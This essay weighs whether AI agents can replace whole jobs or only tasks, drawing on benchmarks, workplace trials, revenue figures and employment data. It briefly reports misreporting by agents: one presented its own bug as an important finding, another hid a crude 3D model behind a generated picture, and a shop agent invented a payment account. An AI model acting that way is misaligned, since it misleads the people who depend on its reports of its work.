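Longer tests cost more, but an employer could run one during ordinary work. Every month or so, the firm could give the same new assignment to its agent and to a fresh copy with the same model and tools but none of the accumulated memory. If a manager who doesn't know which agent produced which result can't tell the results apart, the experienced agent hasn't learned anything useful for that assignment. A firm can't run this test on a human employee because it can't get a copy of that person without the experience.

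## Can agents do whole projects and jobs?

An agent that never improved with practice could still be worth hiring if its work was good enough from the first day. Researchers have tested agents on work ranging from producing a single document to running a small shop for a month. The results depend a lot on how much the agent knows about the work beforehand and on who decides whether the work is acceptable.

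### Single tasks

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in which people work mostly on computers. In one task described in Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the model acts as a police department's firearms training coordinator and writes a report for the chief on buying new rifles. For each task, the model gets one request, usually with some reference files, and needs to know little else. Professionals from the same occupation compare its work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which.

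In the first results, on 220 of the tasks, the best model did at least as well as the professional 47.6% of the time. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December. Many other scores come from AI judges. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, for example, describes a version in which a Gemini model grades the work. In another version, GDPval-AA, Claude Opus 5.5 scores higher than the newer Claude Fable 5.2, even though *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recommends Fable for the hardest work. These rankings help people compare models, but they don't show employers whether the work is good enough to use.

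According to the podcast Justified Posteriors, human judges agreed on which piece of work was better only about 70% of the time. In 2.7% of the tasks that AI lost, it made a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. At that rate, an agent that did 1,000 of these tasks and lost half of them would make 13 or 14 such errors, which few employers would tolerate from a person. One of the podcast's hosts also argued that producing documents isn't the core of many office jobs, because much of the work is coordinating with other people.

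*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of single tasks, used over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers to measure how well AI did more than 6,000 text tasks. It found that AI had mostly improved gradually, on many tasks at once. That makes Aschenbrenner's sonic boom less likely, though a firm's savings could still jump when gradual progress lets AI do the last task in a job.

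*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The test scatters requirements across files and messages, as offices usually do, but still gives the agent a defined assignment. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews this test, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects. It concludes that the tasks are too self-contained for even high scores to show that AI could take over a profession.

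### How long a task can be

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. For METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), people with the right expertise did a range of software and reasoning tasks, and METR compared their times with each model's results. If a task takes a person t hours and the model succeeds with probability p, the fitted curve is

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

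Here h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for the best model two months earlier. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon completes 80% of three-hour tasks, 20% of 48-hour tasks and 7% of tasks that take a month of full-time work. For an employer who needs work to be right four times out of five, the model's horizon is therefore three hours.

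The 12-hour figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks left that the model couldn't do. The pace of improvement is more certain. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

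METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports the new results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. But METR rates Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at this work, while it rated models a year ago as clearly below it. OpenAI found that its models did worse on real assignments from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

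The choice of human comparison matters even more for a drop-in worker. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it would take a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. Someone who has worked on the project for six months might finish a two-hour task much sooner. An agent could therefore have a very long horizon and still be no substitute for an experienced employee. Most of METR's tasks also involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be very different.

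### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers many more kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects from the freelance market, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. Freelancers spent over 6,000 hours on them and earned more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. That averages about 25 hours and $600 per project. The agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

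When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The rate has since risen again, and Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2's gain is large enough to show that it can do work AI previously could not.

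Some of the improvement came from a better set-up. The newer agents had a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 per project. If a firm spent the full $150 on every project and threw away the failures, each usable project would cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. Agents would be much cheaper for a firm that knew in advance which projects they could do.

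It takes a person to check whether an agent has completed a project acceptably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human evaluations of earlier models' work. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and show it in realistic pictures. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, which is still difficult for agents.

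Longer projects weren't harder for the agents. In minutes, they could finish some coding or digital art projects that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game. An employer can therefore learn very little about this mix of work from a time horizon.

### Work at one company

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, which is closer to a job because the reviewers know what they would expect from a colleague. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new hire, and one attempt at each task without human help.

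Epoch AI graded agents' work against the requirements it would set for an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Their work could still be helpful, but a person would have had to find and correct the mistakes.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set such a tight limit on answer length that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but crammed far too much information into one graphic. A human designer given the same assignment made a clean, simple chart.

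Epoch AI left basic chart-making out of the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. The firm now partly automates this task in its daily work. This lends some support to the task view, since the firm got a useful saving while its staff kept their jobs.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six newer models. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre to the standard Epoch AI would expect of a contractor. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of general ability. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

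A model can average 82% without completing a single task to the employee standard because small chances of failure add up, as they did across the analyst's ten tasks. An agent with an independent 82% chance of meeting each of ten requirements would meet all ten only about 14% of the time.

A complete research project was harder still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper they hadn't seen. In experiments, the agents' best technique achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

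### A month in charge of a shop

Few trials have left an agent in a role for weeks. For Project Vend in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices, talked to customers and asked people to fill the shelves. The shop's full history wouldn't fit in the context window, so the agent kept notes. Anthropic and Andon Labs could tell from the accounts whether the shop was making money, so they didn't need a panel of judges.

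The agent lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When somebody offered $100 for soft drinks that cost $15, it only said it would keep the request in mind. Customers also talked it into discounts. After one customer pointed out that a discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when almost all of the customers worked there, the agent announced that it would stop offering discounts, but it started again within days.

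Anthropic continued the project with newer models, better records of customers and orders, and rules such as checking the price and delivery time before making an offer. By December 2025, loss-making weeks had mostly disappeared, although people could still persuade the agent to make bad deals. Anthropic thought the procedures had helped a lot. Since the agent's weights didn't change as it worked, the improvement came from people choosing better models and writing better rules. Every improved its project manager, Claudie, in the same way.

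### Why the agents failed

These trials give some idea of whether agents mainly lack the ability to learn on the job. The table sorts the agents' failures by most likely cause.

| Failure | Likely cause | Would learning from earlier work help? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop agent started offering discounts again | It didn't retain the lesson | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 made a cluttered graphic despite many examples | Poor taste, or a failure to learn from the examples | Probably, if a designer corrected it |
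| Astra mistook its own error for a finding | It didn't check its work properly | Only after somebody pointed out the error |
| Research agents reused ideas and kept first attempts | Weak judgement | A little |
| The shop agent invented a payment account | Unreliability | A little |
| GPT-5.5 covered for a crude 3D model with a generated picture | Weak skills with design software, and a misleading substitute | A little |
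| Agents couldn't transcribe music or test real-time games | Weak perception and computer use | Hardly at all |

Only the discounts are a clear case of an agent losing a lesson it had already received. Most of the others look like weaknesses in general ability, which developers can improve before a customer uses the model.

The freelance projects are the best evidence for this. Freelancers usually haven't worked for the client for six months either. They apply skills from other jobs, which Becker would have called general skills, to a new brief. Fable 5 failed 84% of these projects, and not having a long history with the client can't explain most of those failures. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, 45.6% of the failures in the launch results were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

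Epoch AI's two standards also suggest that agents lack more than familiarity with the organization. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, agents should do most of Epoch AI's tasks as well as a competent contractor and fall short only of an employee. So far, they have rarely met the contractor standard. Nobody trained the agents on their own work for Epoch AI or for the freelance clients, so their rapid gains came from new models and better harnesses.

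Patel could fairly object that these tests are almost bound to give this result. An agent starts each task fresh, works alone and gets no feedback, so the tests can't reveal an inability to learn. A human designer at Epoch AI whose first graphic was cluttered would hear about it and might get the second one right, but a test with one attempt per task doesn't measure that improvement.

Poor judgement also makes learning harder. An agent that prefers its own work to something better will learn the wrong lesson from comparing the two, and one that mistakes its broken experiment for a discovery will write a misleading note about it. For now, such agents need people to find their mistakes, so better memory alone would bring limited gains.

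The learning claim is more convincing where models already do competent work, as in much of programming, because what an agent still lacks compared with an experienced colleague is more likely to be knowledge of the particular workplace. More kinds of work will probably reach that point as models improve. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) already considers Fable 5.2 close to a human expert at most intellectual work on a computer. He says its weaknesses are harder to describe now that they are no longer mainly simple errors or made-up facts. But he points out that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

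### Why nobody has tested a six-month job

A fair test would have to compare agents with newly hired people, because new employees vary and some leave. Suppose managers are satisfied with 90% of the people after six months and 80% of the agents. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 200 of each. At $80,000 a year, six months' pay for the people alone would come to $8 million. Firms would also have to give the agents real customers and confidential files, and accept the consequences of their mistakes.

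Judging the work would be difficult too. A freelance project ends with something that an evaluator can compare with a professional's version, but after six months a good employee may have kept a client from leaving or stopped a project that would have failed, which leaves no finished work to compare. Even when professionals compare versions of a single GDPval document, they often disagree about which is better.

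Researchers could save time with a simulated office, where an agent can get through six months of messages in a few days. But someone has to describe what the simulated colleagues know and how they react. Such a description leaves out much of the tacit knowledge that makes an experienced employee valuable, unless the researchers can reconstruct it from a real firm's records.

New models also arrive too quickly for long trials. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so a six-month trial might be two models out of date when it ended. An employer would switch to the new model and let it read the old one's notes. Researchers who did the same would have trouble telling how much of the improvement came from experience and how much from the new model.

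## What firms have bought so far

Employers' spending is another kind of evidence about what agents are worth, since employers don't wait for controlled trials before buying. If the whole-job view is right, AI companies' revenue should stay modest compared with wages until agents can hold jobs, and then rise steeply. If the task view is right, revenue should become large while people still hold the jobs. Neither side said beforehand what would count as modest or large, so both can say the present figures support them.

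### Revenue compared with wages

Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal figure that Forlini (2026) repeats in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Together that is $131 billion a year, or about 0.26% of Patel's figure of $50 trillion for the world's wages. It is 1.7% of the $7.5 trillion that American employers pay for jobs people can do from home, though this overstates the American share because some of the revenue comes from other countries.

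Such annual rates are informal estimates that extend a company's revenue over a short period to a full year. OpenAI adds its subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that an earlier figure of $70 billion for OpenAI counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Counted the same way, the two companies' revenues may be much closer than they look.

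Anthropic's quarterly accounts are firmer evidence. Its revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to the amended filing for its share offering (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Customers paid nearly enough to cover the company's expenses in the first nine months of 2026, when revenue was $33.2 billion and expenses were $34.5 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Prices about 4% higher would have covered the difference if customers had bought as much.

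Aschenbrenner extrapolated that a big technology company would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue around mid-2026, before any drop-in worker existed. Anthropic is a few months behind that schedule, and its agents still can't take over most remote jobs. So far, this favors the view that AI can create economic value by doing individual tasks, without replacing whole jobs.

But growth could stop well short of the trillions that Patel and Amodei talk about. OpenAI's annualized revenue hardly moved in two months and was about 20% below the company's own expectations. Insiders blamed customers who hadn't increased their spending and the poor reception of GPT-6.2. That model came out in mid-November, so it can't explain the whole two months. OpenAI replied that its annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. Anthropic warned investors that it doesn't expect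 to keep growing at comparable rates.

The totals also don't show whether customers are buying tools or workers. Revenue of $131 billion a year could come from about 146 million tool users at $75 a month each, or from 8.2 million agents that each replace a worker earning $80,000 and cost a fifth of that wage.

Outside programming, customers are paying for a tool. Anthropic earns less than $75 a month on average from each person who uses its business product for work other than programming, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). That is less than two hours' pay for someone on $80,000 a year. It wouldn't be enough to hire a financial analyst, but a firm could easily justify it if the tool saved each employee an afternoon a month.

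Some firms spend far more, with about 250 customers each paying Anthropic more than $10 million over twelve months, enough for 125 salaries of $80,000. More than 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000. Nobody outside these firms knows how much of this spending replaced wages. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charges for the text its models process, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions. Charging by use doesn't show that the models replace workers, even if it looks a little like paying for labour, because firms also pay for electricity by use.

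Growth has come mainly from existing customers. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which normally means that customers who were paying a year ago now pay nine times as much in total. The share of businesses in Ramp's index that pay for AI tools, however, hardly rose in August. Firms that find a good use for the models evidently expand their use quickly, while others are slow to start.

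This spending may be easier to reverse than a payroll. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described firms pushing back against their AI bills in June, when Anthropic was on track for nearly $50 billion in annual revenue. Its revenue still grew by more than 60% in the next few months, but Ducellier's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) lists the volatility of its large customers among the risks.

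Falling prices complicate the comparison with wages. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer who switched would have to give the model 67% more work for Anthropic to earn the same revenue. The work that firms hand to AI could therefore be growing much faster than revenue.

### Anthropic as its own customer

Anthropic has probably come closer than any other firm to spending as much on AI as on people. According to Linford's account of the amended filing, from April 2026 its staff's use of Claude was worth more than its payroll at the prices customers pay. On average, then, an employee earning $300,000 would be using Claude at a rate of more than $300,000 a year.

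If each dollar spent on Claude replaced five dollars of pay, as in the starting case of the wage-bill calculation, this much use would do the work of five more Anthropics. METR estimated that the company's speed on well-scoped tasks doubled over a year. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that much of the spending buys something other than cheaper labor. Some of it probably pays for experiments and repeated attempts that nobody would have paid a person to make.

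Anthropic uses its own tool under conditions that few firms could copy. It pays for the computing rather than the customer price, and its staff would presumably use less if each request cost the company what it costs a customer such as a bank. It also employs unusually many programmers, who work with the tool their colleagues are building.

The company was still recruiting. According to Linford, junior people fell from 27% to 9% of its new technical hires, while the share of work sessions spent supervising agents rose to 22%. The number of juniors hired may not have fallen, since the company would have hired as many as before if it had tripled its technical hiring. Still, one firm has found uses for AI worth as much as its whole payroll without eliminating that payroll, which the whole-job view gives little reason to expect.

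### Handing work over

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, counts a conversation as automation if the user gives Claude a task and takes the result with little discussion, and as augmentation if the two work on it together. In the September 2025 report, about half of conversations in the Claude app were automation. Among businesses that connect their own software to the model, the figure was 77%.

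That seems to conflict with the Google report, in which people rarely tried to automate a whole task, partly because the two companies measured different things. Google looked at one kind of work and at conversations, which by definition involve a person. When a firm's software sends Claude 10,000 invoices to total overnight, nobody is there to collaborate, so all 10,000 requests count as automation.

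A firm that uses AI to enter 10,000 invoice totals has still automated only one task. The clerk who used to enter them may also chase late payments and know which supplier always gets the tax wrong. A high automation share is evidence that firms will hand over bounded work they can specify in advance, but not that they have handed over whole jobs like the clerk's.

Anthropic's figures for supervision show an arrangement between the two. A programmer who sets several agents to work and checks the results has delegated most of the programming but kept the job. If that arrangement spreads, usage data will show automation rising even though the same people remain responsible for the work.

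### Agents that stay on

Some newer agents are closer in form to a drop-in worker because they have a continuing role and can act without being asked. OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta sells a competing agent, Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

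Users trust these agents with money and with messages sent in their name, which is more than many firms allow a new hire in the first week. But the count of Muse accounts comes from the seller and doesn't show how many people use the agent every day, or what they use it for. Personal errands also require an agent to remember less than most jobs do. It can search the user's inbox and past orders each time to find which airline they prefer or when their car insurance runs out.

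Vendors have sold "AI employees" to firms since at least 2024, when Cognition, a start-up, introduced its agent Devin as an AI software engineer. Devin stores tips and instructions from the firm's programmers in an external memory and retrieves them in later sessions. In a November 2025 review of Devin's performance, Cognition said the agent did best on assignments with clear requirements and checkable results that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours, and coped badly when the requirements changed partway through. The review describes an agent that completes individual tasks rather than one that fills a whole job, even though Cognition has a commercial incentive to present Devin as an employee.

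The payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Models have improved a lot since then, so Klarna's experience isn't good evidence about what an agent could do now. It does show why a vendor's count of "equivalent" workers isn't a count of jobs. Klarna based the 700 figure on the number of conversations, and people may well have handled the difficult ones.

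The company Every first gave each employee an agent, then moved to shared agents with defined jobs. The result was more like a set of services than a second staff. If other firms do the same, the vendors' term "employee" will be more marketing than a description of how firms use these agents.

### Why adoption has been slow

Patel thinks the slow spread of AI shows that the models lack important abilities. In his December 2025 essay, he argues that a human-level AI would spread through firms faster than human employees do, because it could read a company's messages and documents in minutes and every copy could share what the others had learned. Hiring it would also be less risky. Firms struggle to tell good employees from bad ones in an interview, but they could take on another copy of an AI they had already tested. Since firms accept the expense and risk of hiring people, he reasons that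 if they aren't rushing to hire AI, it can't be as useful as a person.

The usual reply is that reorganisation takes years, as it did with electricity. Amodei gave Patel a milder version, saying that AI was spreading faster than any earlier technology but not instantly. Large companies adopt a tool like Claude Code months later than start-ups because lawyers and security staff have to approve it and managers have to explain it to thousands of people.

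Meta's experience shows what else can hold a firm back. According to Linford, its agents wrote 220% more code, but the company shipped only 36% more features, and it shelved plans to cut teams by up to 60%. Simple arithmetic can produce a gap like that. Suppose writing code takes up a share s of the time needed to ship a feature, and agents make that part 3.2 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The number of features then rises by a factor of

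1 / (s/3.2 + 1 − s).

If s is 39%, the factor is about 1.36. It can be this low simply because people still decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks. The calculation may overstate the gain because it treats more code as faster coding, when agents may just write longer programs.

The same thing can happen without a company in charge. AI tools found bugs in the database program PostgreSQL faster than its volunteers could fix them. Linford reports that the volunteers carried 1,169 fixes back to released versions this year, up from 724 last year, and the next version was late.

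Both sides can cite these cases. Narayanan and Kapoor would see them as ordinary examples of a technology waiting for people to change how they work. Patel could attribute the delay to what the agents still can't do. He could argue that a good human engineer reviews code as well as writing it, so a firm that could hire more such engineers at once wouldn't have this bottleneck.

He seems right that reorganisation can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and its customers can't have improved that much at managing change. The models changed most, and revenue rose within months of their becoming able to do long programming assignments. If firms were as slow as the reply implies, that should have taken much longer.

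Spending on AI for coding grew fast, but not because models had begun to learn on the job, since their weights stayed as fixed as before. This growth supports Patel's general point that missing abilities hold back spending, but counts against his view that learning on the job is the ability that matters most. Programming is also where firms need to reorganise least, so the argument that slow reorganisation holds back spending is stronger for an insurer or a hospital.

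The Economic Index report suggested an explanation consistent with both sides' views. Complex work needs a lot of background information, which in many firms is scattered across systems or exists only in people's heads. A firm can gather this information and write it down, but that reorganisation is slow and expensive. Or it could use an agent that asks around and remembers the answers, as a new colleague does. Until agents can do that, an outside observer can't tell whether the firm is slow or the agent is inadequate.

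### Jobs that disappeared before anyone was hired

If agents were taking over whole jobs, employment should eventually fall. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the gap came from slower hiring rather than layoffs. The researchers named AI as a possible cause.

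The replacement of whole jobs did not start the decline, which began in April 2023, when ChatGPT was five months old and no agent could do an afternoon's work alone. AI may have taken over as a cause later, but firms had also recruited heavily after the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs depends on the assumed trend, and would be lower if white-collar hiring was going to slow down anyway.

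Call centres should give a clearer signal, because the work is mostly conversation and companies record nearly all of it. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, estimates that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

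A fall of 5.3% in almost three years is real but small for an occupation that many people expected AI to replace first. Employment also hasn't fallen everywhere. The Philippine industry association says that its contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). The association has an interest in reporting growth, and its members also do other kinds of office work. But companies may also offer more service as it becomes cheaper.

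Even if AI certainly caused a fall in employment, the fall wouldn't show whether AI had replaced whole jobs. A call centre with 100 employees could shrink by 5% in two ways. It could buy five AI agents that each take over a whole job, and not replace five people who leave. Or it could use software that answers the simplest questions and saves everyone 5% of their time, so that 95 people can do the work of 100, and again not replace five people who leave. Nobody is laid off in either case, and the employment statistics are identical.

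In the first version, the 95 who stayed take the same mix of calls as before, but in the second they no longer get the easy calls and spend the day on angry customers and unusual problems. To tell the two apart, researchers would need the firm's AI bill and records of what each employee did before and after the firm adopted the software. Firms have most of those records, but national employment surveys don't collect them.

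## Which side makes persistence and unified agency indispensable

The whole-job view makes a lasting agent indispensable only if jobs also require learning on the job. On this view, most of the value comes from agents that hold jobs. If no agent can hold a job without learning from it, most of the value depends on persistence, which means that an agent carries its own state from one session to the next. On the task view, persistence is optional. Software that totals invoices doesn't need to retain last month's invoices, because the clerk who chases late payments remembers them.

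A system has unified agency if it is a single agent with one integrated body of memory and goals, rather than a set of separate services. Neither view requires it. A firm could fill one job with six services that read and write the same records, or use a single agent for one task.

### Four features of a lasting worker

People tend to imagine the drop-in worker as an individual that remembers its work, gets better at it and can keep going for days. Existing systems have some of these features without the others. Claudie, Every's AI project manager, has persistence in text. It starts each session from a handbook of earlier lessons, while its weights stay the same. Cursor's Composer has persistence in weights, but the updates don't let it remember any one programmer's last session. The agents in *EdgeBench* worked on one task for 12 hours at a stretch. An ordinary chatbot is a fairly unified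 agent for ten minutes, with one conversation and one purpose, but it keeps nothing afterwards unless the harness saves it.

The table lists which features each position needs.

| Position | Notes kept between sessions | Weights that change after release | Long uninterrupted work | One unified agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole jobs matter, and text can't carry what workers learn | Useful but not enough | Needed | Needed in many jobs | Optional if copies can share what they learn |
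| Whole jobs matter, and good notes are enough | Needed | Optional | Needed in many jobs | Optional |
| Whole jobs matter, and long context is enough | Needed where the firm has no other record | Optional | Needed in many jobs | Optional |
| Whole jobs matter, and developers can teach them in advance | Needed only for local facts | Optional | Needed in many jobs | Optional |
| Separate tasks capture most of the value | Optional | Optional | Needed for long tasks | Optional |

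Patel holds the first position. Jay's argument for notes fits the second, and Amodei's expectations fit the third. Mechanize is betting on the fourth.

The long-context position ends up needing persistence, at least in text, as agents take over more of the work. On this view, a fresh model could read the firm's emails and documents every morning, so the firm's records would last and the agent's own state wouldn't need to. This works while people still write those records. Programmers wrote the codebases that coding agents now read, and a host who complains by email leaves the complaint where any later session can find it. But if an agent takes over the job, it will often be the only one who heard the complaint. As agents do more of the work, they have to write more of the firm's records.

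The need for long uninterrupted work doesn't distinguish replacing whole jobs from automating individual tasks. A freelance architecture project may take a person 25 hours and still be one task, while a receptionist's job consists mostly of tasks that take a few minutes.

### Whether a job needs one agent

The best reason to want one agent in a job is that a shared record contains only what somebody thought worth recording. Suppose a client mentions on the phone that she may close her Spanish office. The agent that answers calls has no reason to treat this as important, so it doesn't write it down, and the agent that prepares her annual contract doesn't have the information. A single agent that did both tasks would be more likely to connect the remark to the contract.

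A single agent has a similar problem over time, because after each compaction it has only a summary of its earlier work, like a colleague taking over the job. A unified agent has the clearest advantage in work that fits into one context window, such as a single negotiation. Over a year, much of that advantage disappears unless the agent can search a full record well or learn by updating its weights.

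Firms also want consistent decisions. An insurer shouldn't pay one claim and refuse another just like it because different agents handled them. Copies of one model with the same instructions will probably agree more than ten people would. But if each copy learns from its own customers, their decisions may diverge, and the insurer will need to merge what they learn or let one agent settle the difficult claims. So learning on the job can create a need for unity that doesn't arise with fixed models.

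Accountability is a weaker reason. Whether the firm uses one agent or six, a person or the supplier has to answer for the result. Six services with separate logs may even make it easier to trace a mistake to its source.

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the broader economic argument that competition will favour AI that acts for itself over tool AI, which only gives answers and leaves people to decide whether to act on them. Gwern's reason is that the person becomes the slowest part of the process. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in a trading firm's decisions, better software can at most double the firm's speed. Chess went through the same change. In contests where people teamed up with programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later the people mainly picked between the programs' suggestions, and by about 2007 human errors as trivial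 as clicking the wrong square increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that acting helps a system learn, because it can choose which information to get. A video-editing agent would learn more by asking the host about two cuts it can't choose between than about ten it is already sure of. This does support persistence, since asking is of little use unless the agent keeps the answer.

Gwern's essay also gives a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as any tool, because it can choose to only answer questions, and can do better whenever acting helps. By the same reasoning, an agent with memory should never do worse than one without, because it can ignore its notes. But in several of the tests described earlier, memory sometimes made agents worse. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. One workplace may never provide enough data for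 an agent to learn which notes to ignore.

Removing human overseers doesn't require a unified agent. A trading firm could do it by using one service to forecast prices, another to decide how much to buy and a third to place the order. Gwern's argument against keeping people in every decision is strong, but it doesn't settle how firms should organise the AI that replaces them.

### The case for services

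The engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argues for that kind of arrangement in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes a model he calls comprehensive AI services. In this model, general intelligence comes from a growing collection of services, including services that develop new ones. Some services can be agents with bounded jobs. One service can coordinate the rest and give the customer a single point of contact, so a firm could deal with what looks like one remote worker even though no single service holds all of the memory and goals.

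Drexler thinks a single all-purpose agent only hides complexity, because it still has to contain every function that separate services would provide. Language models have weakened this argument, because one model can now translate, write programs and draft contracts, so a developer no longer has to build a separate system for each. But a firm can still give copies of that model separate roles, instructions and permissions.

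Separate systems can also check one another. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a good reason not to let an agent be the only judge of its output. A reviewer built on the same model may also favor that model's work, so a firm would do better to use a different model or a person.

Drexler's best argument is that a company can collect experience from many agents and train them all together, whereas people have to learn most things individually. His example is self-driving cars. Tesla was then building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware, and a car that learned only from its own journeys couldn't have competed. N agents collect a given amount of experience in roughly 1/N of the time one agent would need, and each agent's share of the training cost is 1/N. If the company corrects each new error promptly, the chance that any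 particular agent makes that error is also at most about 1/N.

Suppose customer-service agents need an hour of human advice on each of 500 unusual situations. An agent that learns alone needs 500 hours of advice. If 1,000 agents share the lessons, those 500 hours average out to half an hour per agent.

This works only if the agents do similar work, as Drexler recognises. For a skill that only one laboratory needs, like reading the biologist's slides, N is one and there is nothing to share. A firm could combine a shared model for the common skills with a small adapter or set of notes for each workplace.

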